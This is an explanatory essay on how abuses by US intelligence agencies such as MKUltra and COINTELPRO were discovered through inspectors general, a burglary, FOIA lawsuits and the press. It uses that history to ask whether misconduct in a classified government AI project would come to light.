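# How US intelligence abuses came to light, and what that implies for a classified AI effort

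## US intelligence agencies and the bodies that oversee them

Since the 1960s, many secret programs run by US intelligence agencies have come to light and turned out to be illegal or improper. The FBI disrupted political groups, the CIA opened Americans' mail, and the NSA collected records of domestic phone calls in bulk. The ways outsiders learned of these programs included a burglary, a lawsuit and a leak to a newspaper. Knowing which routes worked, and how often official overseers found the misconduct first, helps indicate whether anyone outside a government effort to build advanced AI would learn of misconduct in it if it ran under the same secrecy rules.

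### What the agencies do

The United States has about eighteen intelligence organizations, and three of them figure in most of the known cases.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gathers intelligence abroad, analyses it for the president and other officials, and carries out covert action, meaning operations to influence events in other countries while concealing the American role. Congress created it in the National Security Act of 1947. The act denied the agency police powers and any role in internal security, so CIA spying on Americans at home counted as a breach of its charter. In vaguer terms, the act also required the CIA to perform "such other functions and duties related to intelligence" as the president's National Security Council might direct, and presidents treated that clause as permission for covert action. Congress did not explicitly authorize covert action in a statute until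 1991, according to Snider's *The Agency and the Hill*, a history of the CIA's dealings with Congress that the agency itself published in 2008.

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), part of the Justice Department, is both a police force for federal crimes and the domestic intelligence service. It looks for foreign spies and terrorists inside the United States, and its agents can make arrests, which CIA officers cannot. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Foreign and American messages travel over the same cables, so the NSA can hardly avoid picking up some of Americans' communications. Much of the law about the NSA concerns what it may do with that material.

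### Who may know of a program

Officials classify information at one of three levels, according to the harm its release could do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. To get access, a person needs a clearance at the right level and a job-related reason to see the information, known as a "need to know".

Officials further restrict the most sensitive programs by placing them in compartments, categories of secrets that each have their own access list. A person joins the list only when someone with authority over the compartment "reads them in", which involves a briefing and a signed promise of secrecy. A colleague who has a Top Secret clearance but isn't on the list may not know that the compartment exists.

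Limiting who knows about a secret program helps protect it, since a spy or a careless employee can give away only what he knows. But it also limits who can object, because a lawyer or an auditor who has never heard of a program cannot ask whether it is legal. Most of the people who could ask are working on it. The executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, but in practice the people best placed to apply that ban are those running the program.

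Members of Congress do not go through a clearance process, because their office gives them access to classified information. That access does not extend to every compartment, and the executive branch largely controls which members hear about the most sensitive programs, and when.

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), in force since 1967, anyone can request records from a federal agency and sue in federal court if the agency refuses. Agencies may withhold properly classified records, and since 1984 the CIA has not had to search its operational files for most requests.

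### Oversight before 1975

For its first quarter century, the CIA answered to a handful of senior legislators. The armed services and appropriations committees of each chamber took on the new agency more or less by default, and each chairman handed the work to a small, informal subcommittee that he led himself. The Senate Armed Services Committee's subcommittee had five members in 1951–52 and three in 1953–54. At first, each subcommittee had only one or two staff members, who also had other duties.

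The subcommittees overseeing the CIA rarely met. Snider found that the Senate Armed Services subcommittee met once in 1951, and that its counterpart on the Senate Appropriations Committee met once in 1956 and not at all in 1957. Usually nobody made a transcript, and often the only record was a memorandum by someone from the CIA who attended. The subcommittees had nowhere to store secret papers, so after meetings the CIA took away its documents and any notes the legislators had written. The director kept the most sensitive matters for private talks with the chairmen.

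In 1956 Senator Mike Mansfield tried to replace this system of oversight with a joint congressional committee that had a professional staff. During the debate he asked Leverett Saltonstall, the senior Republican on Armed Services, how often the overseers met with the CIA. Saltonstall answered that they met at least twice a year in one committee and once in the other. He said the trouble with asking questions was that "we might obtain information which I personally would rather not have". The Senate rejected Mansfield's proposal, 59 to 27.

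CIA veterans later said the agency had begged Congress for attention. "We couldn't get them to sit still and listen," said Walter Pforzheimer, its legislative counsel in those years. Directors did press the subcommittees to meet more often, and contact grew. CIA officials met the four subcommittees 34 times in 1965, but the growth did not last everywhere, and the Senate Armed Services subcommittee held no meetings in 1971. The veterans' account is also incomplete, because the agency worked behind the scenes against every proposal for a joint committee. It opposed them because a joint committee would have had a staff able to probe, while the existing staff only listened to briefings.

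By then its chairman was John Stennis of Mississippi. In 1973 James Schlesinger, who was briefly CIA director that year, tried to give Stennis a full account of the agency's operations abroad. Stennis stopped him and said, "Just go ahead and do it, but I don't want to know!", according to *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (Johnson, 2003). Johnson, a political scientist, cites his own earlier work for the exchange, so it is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, but it is consistent with what Saltonstall had told the whole Senate seventeen years earlier.

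Some of the overseers did find out, so not wanting to know was only part of the problem. Also in 1973, William Colby, the nominee to succeed Schlesinger, told four leaders of the armed services committees, including Stennis, that the CIA had compiled a file of its own questionable activities, such as opening mail and watching Americans. Three accepted Colby's assurance that the activities had ended. The fourth, Representative Lucien Nedzi, read the file and took no further action in his subcommittee. Snider writes that the subcommittees "had known nothing of these activities", which seems fair for the years when the programs were running. But by the summer of 1973 their leaders knew enough to ask, and they still told the public nothing.

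### What Congress built afterwards

Newspaper reports of domestic spying in December 1974 ended the old arrangement. That month Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which required the president to personally approve each CIA covert action and report it to six committees. Most of the present system followed over the next three decades.

The intelligence committees came first. The Senate created its Select Committee on Intelligence on 19 May 1976, on the advice of the Church Committee, the Senate inquiry of 1975–76 into intelligence abuses. The House created its own permanent committee in July 1977. Both can hold hearings, nearly always closed, demand documents and testimony, and set annual limits on intelligence spending. Previously, only ten or twelve legislators at a time had access to CIA information. The new committees had 28 members between them, and within two years they had 50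 staff in the Senate and 20 in the House who worked only on intelligence oversight. Older committees kept a share of the work, and the Judiciary committees in particular continued to oversee the FBI.

In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which set up a court of sitting federal judges, chosen by the chief justice, to rule on national-security wiretaps. To tap someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes, the government must normally show the court probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The court meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. Since 2008 it has also reviewed the general rules for obtaining from American companies the communications of foreigners abroad, but it does not approve each target.

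The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 turned the committees' expectations into duties. Agencies must keep both committees "fully and currently informed", which covers failures and significant activities still being planned. They may not refuse a document on the ground that handing it to the committees would itself be an unauthorized disclosure. The act has soft spots all the same:

- The committees' approval is not necessary for an operation to begin.
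- In extraordinary circumstances the president may inform only eight people, the leaders of the two chambers and of the two committees (the "gang of eight").
- If the president gives no advance notice of a covert action, notice must follow "in a timely fashion", which the act does not define.
- There are no criminal penalties for breaking it.

The third of these mattered within a few years. The Reagan administration sold arms to Iran without telling the committees for ten months, and the Justice Department then argued that the president had almost unlimited discretion over when to notify them. Congress responded in 1991 by requiring the president to approve every covert action in writing beforehand, with an understanding that the committees would be notified "within a few days".

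The same affair led to an independent inspector general for the CIA, who investigates the agency from within. The CIA had employed an inspector general since 1952, but his reports stayed inside the agency. A 1989 law requires the inspector general to report regularly to Congress and to tell the committees about any investigation of the director. The director can still stop an inquiry, but the committees will learn that he did. The large agencies also have compliance offices, whose staff check daily work against the legal rules.

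The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gave intelligence staff a lawful way to bring a complaint to Congress. The employee goes to the inspector general, who has fourteen days to decide whether the complaint is credible and, if it is, sends it through the head of the agency to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not pass it on, the employee may approach the committees directly, but must first tell management and get instructions on how to protect the secrets involved. The agency therefore learns of the complaint either way. As first written, the act offered less protection than its title suggested. Snider describes the remedy for retaliation as a second complaint through the same system.

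The newest body is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress created within the White House in 2004 and made an independent agency in 2007. Its five members, no more than three of them from one party, review counterterrorism programs for their effect on privacy and liberty. They have access to classified material and publish reports. Agencies can ignore their advice, and vacancies have at times left the board unable to do much.

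Few of these bodies can stop a program. The surveillance court can reject an application, and Congress can withhold funding. The others investigate, advise and report, mostly to people who are also bound to secrecy.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Overseers can learn of trouble by searching for it or by waiting for a complaint. Political scientists usually call these police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight, terms from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984). In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do, on its own initiative, to catch violations and discourage new ones. Unannounced restaurant inspections work this way. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine what agencies do, accuse them of violations and seek a remedy. A health department relies on this kind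 of oversight when it waits for diners to report food poisoning.

The labels describe how an overseer finds out about a problem, whatever office he works in. An inspector general is patrolling when he audits a random batch of files and answering an alarm when he opens a case because an employee complained.

Fire-alarm oversight, in which legislators respond to complaints, saves them time because they spend none on agencies that nobody complains about. A Congress that looks inattentive may be relying on others to watch. McCubbins and Schwartz found this method more common than routine monitoring. Later survey work that Johnson cites suggests that congressional committees had come to do more routine monitoring, at least in domestic policy.

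Because intelligence programs are secret, few outsiders can alert Congress to problems, as Grossman and Simon (2008) point out in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth*. A farmer knows when the Agriculture Department has treated him badly, but the target of a secret wiretap does not know he has anything to complain about. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, told them that intelligence is "a black box", without the reporters, interest groups and academics who follow the rest of the government. The remaining sources of warning are whistleblowers inside the agency and leaks to the press.

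There are reasons to doubt that the committees patrol harder to make up for this. Patrolling a secret agency wins members no votes, because they cannot tell voters about problems they fixed behind closed doors. Officials can also volunteer little. Mike DeWine, a former senator, described witnesses who answer what they are asked, "but you have to ask the right questions", which is difficult for a member who does not know the program exists. Grossman and Simon conclude that the committees remain largely reactive, though they allow that closed hearings have some force because officials dislike being shamed even in private. Their essay relies on interviews with two former committee chairmen and a few well-known episodes, so it is better evidence of why patrols might fail than of how often they did.

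### What counts as an abuse

Who finds abuses first depends on what counts as an abuse. Here, an abuse is conduct by an intelligence agency that a court, an inspector general or an official inquiry later found unlawful or outside the agency's authority, or that the government ended as improper. Such conduct counts even if a president approved it at the time.

Intelligence failures and policies that were merely unpopular are not abuses in this sense. Congress held hearings on the CIA's failure to foresee the Iraqi coup of 1958, but that failure was an error, not misconduct. The CIA's propaganda against Salvador Allende in Chile's 1970 presidential election drew fierce criticism when it leaked in 1974, but the Nixon administration had directed the campaign. Congress responded by setting a new rule for the future, the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, and did not find that the propaganda had broken the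 law.

Because this definition relies on the judgment of official bodies, it excludes misconduct that none of them ever ruled on, as well as anything still secret. Any count will also omit abuses that an agency's own lawyers caught and stopped without a published record, which makes internal oversight look worse than it was.

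## What it means for an abuse to come to light

A historian who writes that an abuse "came to light" in a certain year may be referring to any of four events: someone inside the agency objected to the conduct or put it on record, an overseer learned of it, the public learned of it, or someone with authority stopped it or tried to repair the harm.

These events can happen in any order, and years apart. The CIA had already stopped opening mail when William Colby told the armed services leaders about it in 1973, and the public learned of it after that. Judges on the surveillance court approved the NSA's bulk collection of phone records starting in 2006, a leak revealed it to the public in 2013, and Congress ended it in 2015.

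The CIA's drug experiments are a harder test, because at least four different people or bodies have some claim to have discovered them.

### How MKUltra came out

MKUltra was the code name for a CIA program, approved in April 1953, that researched drugs and other means of controlling human behavior. The abuse at issue here is that CIA officers and their partners gave LSD to people who did not know they were taking it.

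Officials outside the technical staff that ran the program learned of the abuse almost at once. In November 1953 Frank Olson, an Army scientist, fell to his death from a New York hotel window about a week after a CIA officer had secretly given him LSD. *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977), a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence hearing record that reprints a chapter of the Church Committee's report, gives the fullest account of the agency's response. By 2 December the CIA's inspector general was noting in his diary what the officers had known about the drug. In January 1954 the agency's general counsel wrote to him that the failure to take reasonable precautions was "culpable negligence". Allen Dulles, the CIA director, sent critical letters to two of the officers responsible. His deputy told the officers that the letters were not reprimands,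 and they read them and handed them back.

Dulles's letters are dated 12 February 1954. On the same day, the inspector general reviewed a report on another MKUltra project. In that report, the same officers said one purpose of the project was to observe "unwitting persons" being questioned after they had been given a drug. The Church Committee found no evidence that anyone ended the project.

In 1957 the inspector general's staff surveyed the whole technical division. They apparently never heard of the tests on unwitting people, but they saw enough that the inspector general called the division's activities "unethical and illicit". He concluded that the agency should conceal them from the American public as well as from the enemy.

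The tests came up again in 1963, when an inspector surveying the same division found evidence of them by accident. He was near the end of his work and about to move to another post. John Earman, by then the inspector general, set out the findings in the CIA's *Report of Inspection of MKULTRA* (1963), of which he had only one copy made. He wrote that only two people in the division knew the whole program, and that most of what they knew was not on paper. He recommended ending covert testing on unwitting people in the United States, partly because it put citizens' rights in jeopardy. In his covering memorandum to the director, he instead objected to the "excessive risk to the Agency".

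His recommendation met resistance. A memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that collects declassified records, describes a meeting at which Richard Helms, the head of covert operations, and Sidney Gottlieb, the chief of the technical division, argued for continuing the tests. Earman and two of the CIA's most senior officials opposed them. The director postponed a decision for a year and kept the tests frozen. In November 1964 Helms asked him to either resume or cancel them, and he did neither. CIA staff who went through the files in 1975 found no record that anyone had ever lifted the freeze. The testing thus stopped twelve years before the public heard of it, and the agency disciplined no one involved.

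In January 1973 Helms, by then the CIA's director, and Gottlieb agreed to destroy the MKUltra files. Helms was about to leave office and Gottlieb was retiring. Helms later told the Church Committee that he wanted to spare outsiders who had helped the agency any "follow-up or questions, embarrassment". At least one of Gottlieb's assistants protested that the CIA would be unable to reconstruct research on which it had spent millions of dollars.

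The CIA's drug tests became public after a newspaper story about domestic spying, which Seymour Hersh published in the *New York Times* in December 1974. President Ford responded by appointing a commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, which delivered its report on 6 June 1975 (Rockefeller Commission, 1975). Its *Summary of Findings, Conclusions, and Recommendations* opens with the public charges, beginning with large-scale spying on Americans and the keeping of dossiers. The drug tests take up about three pages of one chapter, *Domestic Activities of the Directorate of Science and Technology*. The commissioners reported that the CIA had tested LSD on unsuspecting people, that an unnamed Army employee had died, that the inspector general had questioned the tests in 1963, and that someone had ordered the destruction of 152 files ten years later. They judged the testing "clearly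 illegal". Within six weeks of the report, the *New York Times* was quoting the CIA officer who had shared a hotel room with Olson, the employee who died.

Most of what investigators knew in 1975 came from Earman's report, according to Stansfield Turner, who was CIA director when the Senate held its hearing in 1977. For twelve years, nobody outside the agency had learned anything from the report. It became the main evidence once the other files were gone.

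The commissioners' account was also more favorable to the agency than the internal papers. They described Dulles's letters as reprimands and wrote that the agency had prohibited further testing on unsuspecting people after 1963, although it had only suspended such testing. A first public account can be specific enough to identify an abuse and still be wrong about how the agency responded.

### What the FOIA request added

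John Marks, a former State Department officer, then filed a FOIA request for the CIA's records on the subject and went to court over them. According to his publisher, information on a puzzling suicide, presumably Olson's, first drew Marks to the subject. If so, what the investigators had already made public led to his request.

A CIA employee who handled such requests worked through the lists of retired records, and in March 1977 he found seven boxes of MKUltra papers. The division's budget section had sent them to storage in 1970. The project's own office would normally have kept such papers, so nobody had thought to look in the budget section's boxes. Because of the misfiling, the papers escaped destruction by Gottlieb in 1973, and the CIA staff who searched on the Church Committee's behalf in 1975 missed them.

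The CIA did not tell Congress until July. According to an internal memorandum of 22 June, the agency had committed itself to giving Marks's lawyers the releasable papers by the end of that month, so it could not wait much longer. The official who wrote the memorandum recommended telling the Senate committee before the lawyers heard. Senator Edward Kennedy, whose health subcommittee had investigated the experiments in 1975, said at the August hearing that one individual had "accomplished what two U.S. Senate committees could not".

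That is a fair comment on the search for records, but it goes too far as a claim about who discovered MKUltra. The boxes contained the names of 185 outside researchers and 80 institutions, which gave a far better idea of the program's size. But the Senate's investigators already had Earman's report and payment records for about half of the 149 subprojects. Turner told the senators that the new papers were mostly vouchers and approvals and were not very informative about the work itself. The June memorandum was more favorable, since its author thought that most of the project folders gave a reasonably complete picture of the research. Marks later used 16,000 pages of documents to write a history of the program, *The Search for the Manchurian Candidate* (1979).

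Who discovered MKUltra depends on which event counts as discovery. The general counsel has the best claim to the first recorded objection, in January 1954. The inspector general was the first overseer to know. The Rockefeller Commission told the public. Last, Marks's request produced the surviving papers, long after the tests had stopped.

### The counting rule

Comparing cases requires the same entries for each one. The table gives them, with MKUltra as the worked example.

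| Entry | What it records | MKUltra |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | When the abuse began, according to official findings | 1953 |
| First discovery | The first time anyone outside the chain of command that ran the program learned of the abuse | December 1953 |
| Channel of first discovery | How that person learned | Inspector general's inquiry |
| Public disclosure | The first published account specific enough for outsiders to identify the abuse | June 1975 |
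| Channel of public disclosure | Whose work produced that account | Presidential commission |
| Lag | Years from the start date to public disclosure | 22 |

Some of these entries are debatable even in this well-documented case. Earman dated the start of the covert testing to 1955. Other CIA documents date it to February 1954 at the latest, and the agency told the Church Committee that it began in 1953 and included the experiment on Olson. The lag is therefore between 20 and 22 years. One could also date first discovery to 1963, when an inspector came upon the continuing tests, but the channel would be the same.

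People in a partner agency who help run a program count here as inside the chain of command. Olson's Army colleagues therefore do not count as its discoverers, although a CIA officer told them about the LSD on the night they drank it. An inspector general counts as outside the chain of command and as part of formal oversight, even though in 1953 his reports stayed inside the CIA. That choice favors formal oversight, because without it MKUltra would have no official discoverer before 1975.

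Many cases involve more than one channel, and the count treats them as follows:

- If a reporter obtains an inspector general's secret report, first discovery goes to the inspector general and public disclosure to the press. Neither cancels the other.
- If an insider hands over documents that reveal the abuse by themselves, the channel of disclosure is a leak. If a reporter pieces the story together from many people and records, it is journalism, even when some of those people broke the rules by talking.
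- If a news story prompts an official inquiry, and the inquiry then reveals an abuse that the story had not described, disclosure goes to the inquiry. A note records what prompted it. For MKUltra the note would name Hersh's story.
- Later documents that add detail do not move the date of disclosure. They get an entry of their own only if they reveal a separate abuse.

Briefings are the hardest of the mixed cases to classify, because an official may have sat through one without learning what the program did. John McCone, the CIA director in 1963, testified that nobody had described the drug tests to him in a way that "would have turned on all the lights". According to Gottlieb, the head of the Bureau of Narcotics, whose agents carried out many of the tests, approved the arrangement in general terms and said he did not want the details. The count therefore treats an overseer as having learned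 of an abuse only if there is evidence that someone described the conduct itself to him. It also records whether he found the abuse or the agency told him of it.

A presidential commission is also hard to classify, because it is official but has no standing duty to watch the agencies. This one would not have existed without the newspaper story. In the count, it is an official inquiry, separate from formal oversight. Readers who find this too strict can reclassify it, which would make MKUltra a success for formal oversight on both measures.

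### Why the choice of event matters

Under the strict classification, the claim that formal oversight found MKUltra first is true of its initial discovery but false of its public disclosure. The CIA's own inspector general got the tests stopped years before any reporter knew of them, but the country learned of them only because a newspaper had exposed something else. People defending and criticizing the CIA can each cite one of these facts correctly without noticing that they are talking about different events.

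First discovery is the better measure of whether overseers can find abuses, but a poor measure of whether they do anything useful with what they find. The inspector general knew by early 1954 that drugs were being tested on unwitting people, and the tests went on for another nine years. The 1963 survey was a police patrol in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, and it led to a halt, but only because one inspector happened to see evidence that nobody had meant to show him.

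Public disclosure is the better measure of whether anyone outside government could respond. Ending the tests did not require disclosure, but other responses apparently did. After the revelations of 1975, Kennedy introduced a bill to bring CIA research under the national commission that protected human subjects. The Senate passed it unanimously in 1976, though that alone did not make it law. It was not until 1977 that Turner told Congress the CIA was working with the Justice Department and the health department to see whether anyone could still identify the people it had drugged. By then the destruction of the files had made identifying them much harder, and the seven boxes did not contain their names.

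## Burglary and lawsuits

In the MKUltra case, a FOIA request added to what official investigators had already published. With COINTELPRO, the FBI's secret program to disrupt political groups, official inquiries came only after burglars stole a document with the unexplained word "COINTELPRO" on it and a reporter sued to find out what the word meant.

COINTELPRO was short for "counterintelligence program". From 1956 to 1971 the FBI targeted the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, black political organizations and the student left with methods it had developed against foreign spies. The US Senate Select Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), a report by the Church Committee's staff, counted 2,370 approved actions. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, contacted employers to get people fired, and spread false rumors that members of a group were police informers.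 An internal Justice Department committee concluded in 1974 that many of these actions had exceeded the bureau's authority, so COINTELPRO is an abuse in the sense used here.

### The break-in at Media

By 1970 antiwar activists in Philadelphia were convinced that the FBI had informers among them, but had no proof. William Davidon, a physics professor at Haverford College, proposed to get it from the FBI's own files. Keith Forsyth, one of the people he recruited, explained in WHYY's *How to break into the FBI* (2021) that they expected to find the evidence on paper because bureaucrats keep records of everything, however incriminating.

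The group had eight members. Davidon had considered the FBI's main Philadelphia office, but it was too well guarded, so he chose a small branch in the suburb of Media. Bonnie Raines, who had three young children, visited it posing as a college student researching careers for women in the FBI. She kept her gloves on throughout the interview and noticed that the office had no alarm, the filing cabinets were unlocked, and a large cabinet blocked a second door.

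The burglars entered the FBI office in Media on the night of 8 March 1971, when much of the country was following the heavyweight title fight between Muhammad Ali and Joe Frazier. Forsyth, who had taken a course in lock-picking, found a new lock on the main door that he could not open. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The FBI break-in that exposed J. Edgar Hoover’s misdeeds to be honored* reports that the Media agents had fitted the lock themselves after a senior official at headquarters refused their request for better security. Forsyth instead forced a second door and levered aside the cabinet behind it. Four others then filled suitcases with more than 1,000 documents. One of the burglars later said they left the files on bank robbers because they thought the FBI should keep working on those cases.

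More than 200 agents joined the search for the burglars. The FBI never caught them.

### Who published and who returned the files

The burglars mailed copies of the documents in batches of 10 to 14 pages every few weeks, because Davidon feared that reporters given everything at once would focus on one part. The first batch went to Senator George McGovern, Representative Parren Mitchell, and reporters at the *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Washington Post*.

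Both legislators passed their copies to the FBI. McGovern also condemned the burglary and said it would make investigating the bureau impossible, according to KQED (2014). The two *Times* newspapers also gave their copies back, and covered the files only after the *Post* did. At the *Post* the envelope had gone to Betty Medsger, a 29-year-old religion reporter who had known two of the burglars in Philadelphia but didn't know they were involved. She started writing a story, but Attorney General John Mitchell asked the paper not to publish, and its lawyers gave the same advice. Katharine Graham, the publisher, was also reluctant. Her editor, Ben Bradlee, argued for the story, and at ten that night she agreed to run it.

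Medsger thinks her inexperience helped. In MuckRock's *Remembering the burglary that broke COINTELPRO* (2019), she said that a more experienced Washington reporter would have assumed FBI secrets were off limits, and that it had not occurred to anyone at the *New York Times* to write about them.

The Harvard Crimson (1971) reported at the time that 12 documents had instead gone to Resist, a peace organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which passed them to the newspapers, the two legislators and the *Crimson* itself. The article misdates the burglary by two days, but its writers presumably knew where their own copy came from. Both accounts could be true if the burglars sent out more than one set.

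The first stories were about surveillance. In one memorandum an FBI official recommended more interviews with dissenters because they would "enhance the paranoia endemic in these circles" and convince people that there was "an FBI agent behind every mailbox". In another, J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director since 1924, ordered inquiries into black student groups. Newspapers and some members of Congress called for an investigation. By the end of April it was clear that Congress would not hold one.

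### The routing slip

A later batch included a 1968 routing slip, a cover note that offices attach to a circulating paper, marked "COINTELPRO New Left". It contained a suggestion to send anonymous mailings to college administrators "who have shown a reluctance to take decisive action" against student radicals. Medsger reported on that batch without knowing what "COINTELPRO" meant.

When Medsger read the FBI's 34,000-page file on the burglary many years later, she found that her story had alarmed Hoover and his senior officials because it meant she must also have the slip. The FBI ended all its COINTELPRO operations on 27 April 1971 "for security reasons". The order still allowed similar actions in exceptional cases, and the US Senate Select Committee's staff found three that took place afterwards.

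Fear of exposure thus ended the formal program before any outsider had worked out what it was. A reporter's 1973 lawsuit came too late to contribute to the decision, although a footnote in the Senate staff's report reads as if it had.

### Carl Stern's lawsuit

That reporter was Carl Stern of NBC. In the summer of 1972, while waiting for some papers in a Senate Judiciary Committee office, he leafed through copies of the Media files and noticed the word. Nobody he asked could or would explain it. He filed a FOIA request, which the government refused, and early in 1973 he sued the Justice Department.

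Stern asked only for the documents that had set up the program, ended it, or changed its purpose or scope, not for files on anyone the FBI had targeted. The department admitted that the program existed but claimed that three of FOIA's exemptions let it withhold the papers. Because Stern could hardly argue about documents he had never seen, Judge Barrington Parker read them privately. He rejected all three claims in *Stern v. Richardson* (1973).

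The first exemption covered internal personnel rules, which Parker, following earlier courts, took to mean matters such as parking and lunch hours. The second protected advice given while officials were still deciding on a policy, and these papers were not advice. The third covered investigatory files compiled for law enforcement. An FBI agent had sworn that it applied, but Parker found nothing in the documents that connected COINTELPRO with enforcing any law. It also helped that Stern wanted general directives, not details that could tip off a criminal.

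Stern might well have lost if the FBI had relied on a fourth exemption, for classified information. In January 1973 the Supreme Court had ruled in *Environmental Protection Agency v. Mink* that judges could not inspect classified documents to check whether the executive had classified them properly. Parker could read the documents Stern had requested because the government had not claimed that exemption. In November 1974 Congress overrode President Ford's veto and gave judges the power to examine classified records, though judges have usually deferred to the agencies' sworn explanations.

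Parker ruled for Stern on 25 September 1973. Stern received only four pages, but one of them showed that there had been at least seven COINTELPROs. He reported this on *NBC Nightly News* on 6 December, according to Columbia Journalism School's *1973*, and sued again for more pages. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the second suit produced 50,000 pages in 1974. That figure is doubtful, since the Senate's investigators later based their whole study on a little over 20,000 pages.

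Press accounts also exaggerate how new the lawsuit was. KQED calls it the first FOIA lawsuit in the country, and Medsger told MuckRock that Stern's was the first successful request. Neither claim is right. Parker cited FOIA decisions going back to 1969, including a 1971 case in which two law professors had won access to the National Labor Relations Board's lists of voters in union elections. Harold Weisberg, a writer on the Kennedy assassination, had also sued for FBI records before Stern did, and his case was already before the appeals court. It may be true, however, that none of the earlier cases Parker cited had forced the FBI to open its files on a secret program.

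Official inquiries followed the broadcast. In January 1974 Attorney General William Saxbe ordered an internal review under Henry Petersen, the head of the criminal division. Its lawyers worked mostly from summaries that the FBI had written for them, and a later search of the bureau's files turned up five operations they had missed. The House Judiciary Committee's *FBI Counterintelligence Programs*, the record of a hearing that November, includes a statement by the subcommittee chairman, Don Edwards, that the Media files had first drawn his members' attention to the subject. Congress's auditors had asked in June for access to the FBI's records and still did not have it at the time of the hearing. Edwards was briefed on Petersen's report hours after a Washington newspaper had printed the story.

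Under the counting rule, the 1971 burglary counts as the first discovery of COINTELPRO and a 1973 lawsuit as its public disclosure, a lag of 17 years from the program's start. Treating the burglary as the first discovery is open to challenge. FBI records suggest that the bureau gave members of a House appropriations subcommittee at least some notice of its programs against the Communist Party and the Klan while those programs were running. But the references were usually indirect and left out the techniques most likely to hurt people, and there is no record that anyone notified asked to know more. A reader who thinks these hints were enough would credit formal oversight with the discovery, though not with acting on it.

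### How a lawsuit extracts secrets

An agency can ordinarily ignore an outsider's question, but a judge can order it to answer and punish officials who refuse. People have obtained secrets this way by suing under FOIA, suing over an injury, and defending themselves against criminal charges.

Someone who requests records under the Freedom of Information Act does not have to show that the agency has harmed him or say why he wants them. Once he sues, the agency has to justify what it withholds. Since a 1973 ruling in *Vaughn v. Rosen*, courts have often required agencies to list the withheld documents and give a reason for each. The list can be useful in itself, because the requester learns from it what records exist. Courts let an agency refuse even to confirm or deny that it has any records when the answer would itself disclose a secret.

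A long lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and four other groups produced more than 100,000 pages of government records on the treatment of prisoners in US custody abroad. The groups requested the records in October 2003, citing press reports of abuse. They received almost nothing and sued in June 2004, shortly after photographs from the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq had drawn wide attention to the subject. Judge Alvin Hellerstein ordered the agencies to search for records and account for what they found. The documents the agencies released over the following years included emails by FBI agents who had seen mistreatment at Guantánamo, the Justice Department's legal opinions approving harsh interrogation, and a 2004 report by the CIA's inspector general.

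The government still kept some of the most telling evidence from the ACLU. In November 2005, while the suit was under way, CIA officers destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations. Hellerstein later declined to hold the agency in contempt. The ACLU also won rulings ordering the release of more photographs of abuse, but in 2009 Congress passed a law that let the defense secretary withhold them.

A person who sues over an injury can demand documents from the other side and send it written questions that it must answer under oath. This process, called discovery, can reach records that FOIA exempts from release. But the plaintiff first needs a claim that a court will hear, and the government can claim privilege to withhold records.

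Agents hunting the Media burglars followed and questioned so many activists in Philadelphia that several antiwar groups sued Attorney General Mitchell and Hoover for harassment in July 1971. The government refused to answer the groups' questions, saying it was conducting a criminal investigation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Philadelphia Resistance v. Mitchell*, the judge examined the investigative records privately, accepted that the investigation was genuine, and then considered the questions one at a time. He ordered the government to answer those about the surveillance but not the most sensitive ones. The parties settled in 1974, and the government agreed not to watch or harass the plaintiffs in future.

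*Socialist Workers Party v. Attorney General* went much further. The party, a small Trotskyist group that ran candidates for office, had long believed that the FBI was working against it, and it sued in July 1973. Five months later, one of Stern's four pages listed the party as a COINTELPRO target. The FBI conceded to Senate investigators that the party had never engaged in organized violence.

In discovery and at trial, the party's lawyers established that the FBI had used about 1,300 informers against it between 1960 and 1976, around 300 of whom were members. Agents had also broken into the offices of the party and its youth group at least 204 times and copied or taken thousands of documents. In 1978 Judge Thomas Griesa held the attorney general, Griffin Bell, in contempt for refusing to hand over the files of 18 informers. An appeals court reversed the contempt order the next year, and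 the plaintiffs received only summaries of the files. In 1986, thirteen years after the case began, Griesa ruled that the disruption, the break-ins and the use of informers to gather private information had been unlawful, and he awarded the plaintiffs $264,000.

After Stern's victory, people who thought the FBI had targeted them requested their own files under FOIA, and some used what they received to sue. The Office of Legal Counsel's *FOIA Appeal from Denial of Access to FBI COINTELPRO Files* concerns one such request, made on behalf of Morris Starsky, a professor in Arizona and a member of the Socialist Workers Party. The Justice Department's lawyers thought the exemption for investigatory files technically applied, but they recommended releasing the papers because withholding them would not serve the public interest.

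In criminal cases, prosecutors have to explain where their evidence came from, because a defendant can ask the judge to exclude anything the government obtained unlawfully. A defendant can also ask whether the government has wiretapped him. Keith Forsyth asked in 1972, while facing charges over a raid on a draft board, and learned that the FBI had overheard him on Davidon's telephone. The FBI had tapped that telephone without a warrant until two months before the Media burglary.

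*United States v. Hassanshahi* exposed a much larger program. Federal agents suspected Shantia Hassanshahi, a Californian, of helping to send electrical equipment to Iran. An agent wrote in an affidavit that he had found Hassanshahi by running an Iranian telephone number through a law enforcement database, which he described only vaguely. After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed in 2013 that the NSA collected phone records in bulk, the defense suspected that the agent had searched those records. Judge Rudolph Contreras declined to exclude the evidence but ordered the government to explain the database.

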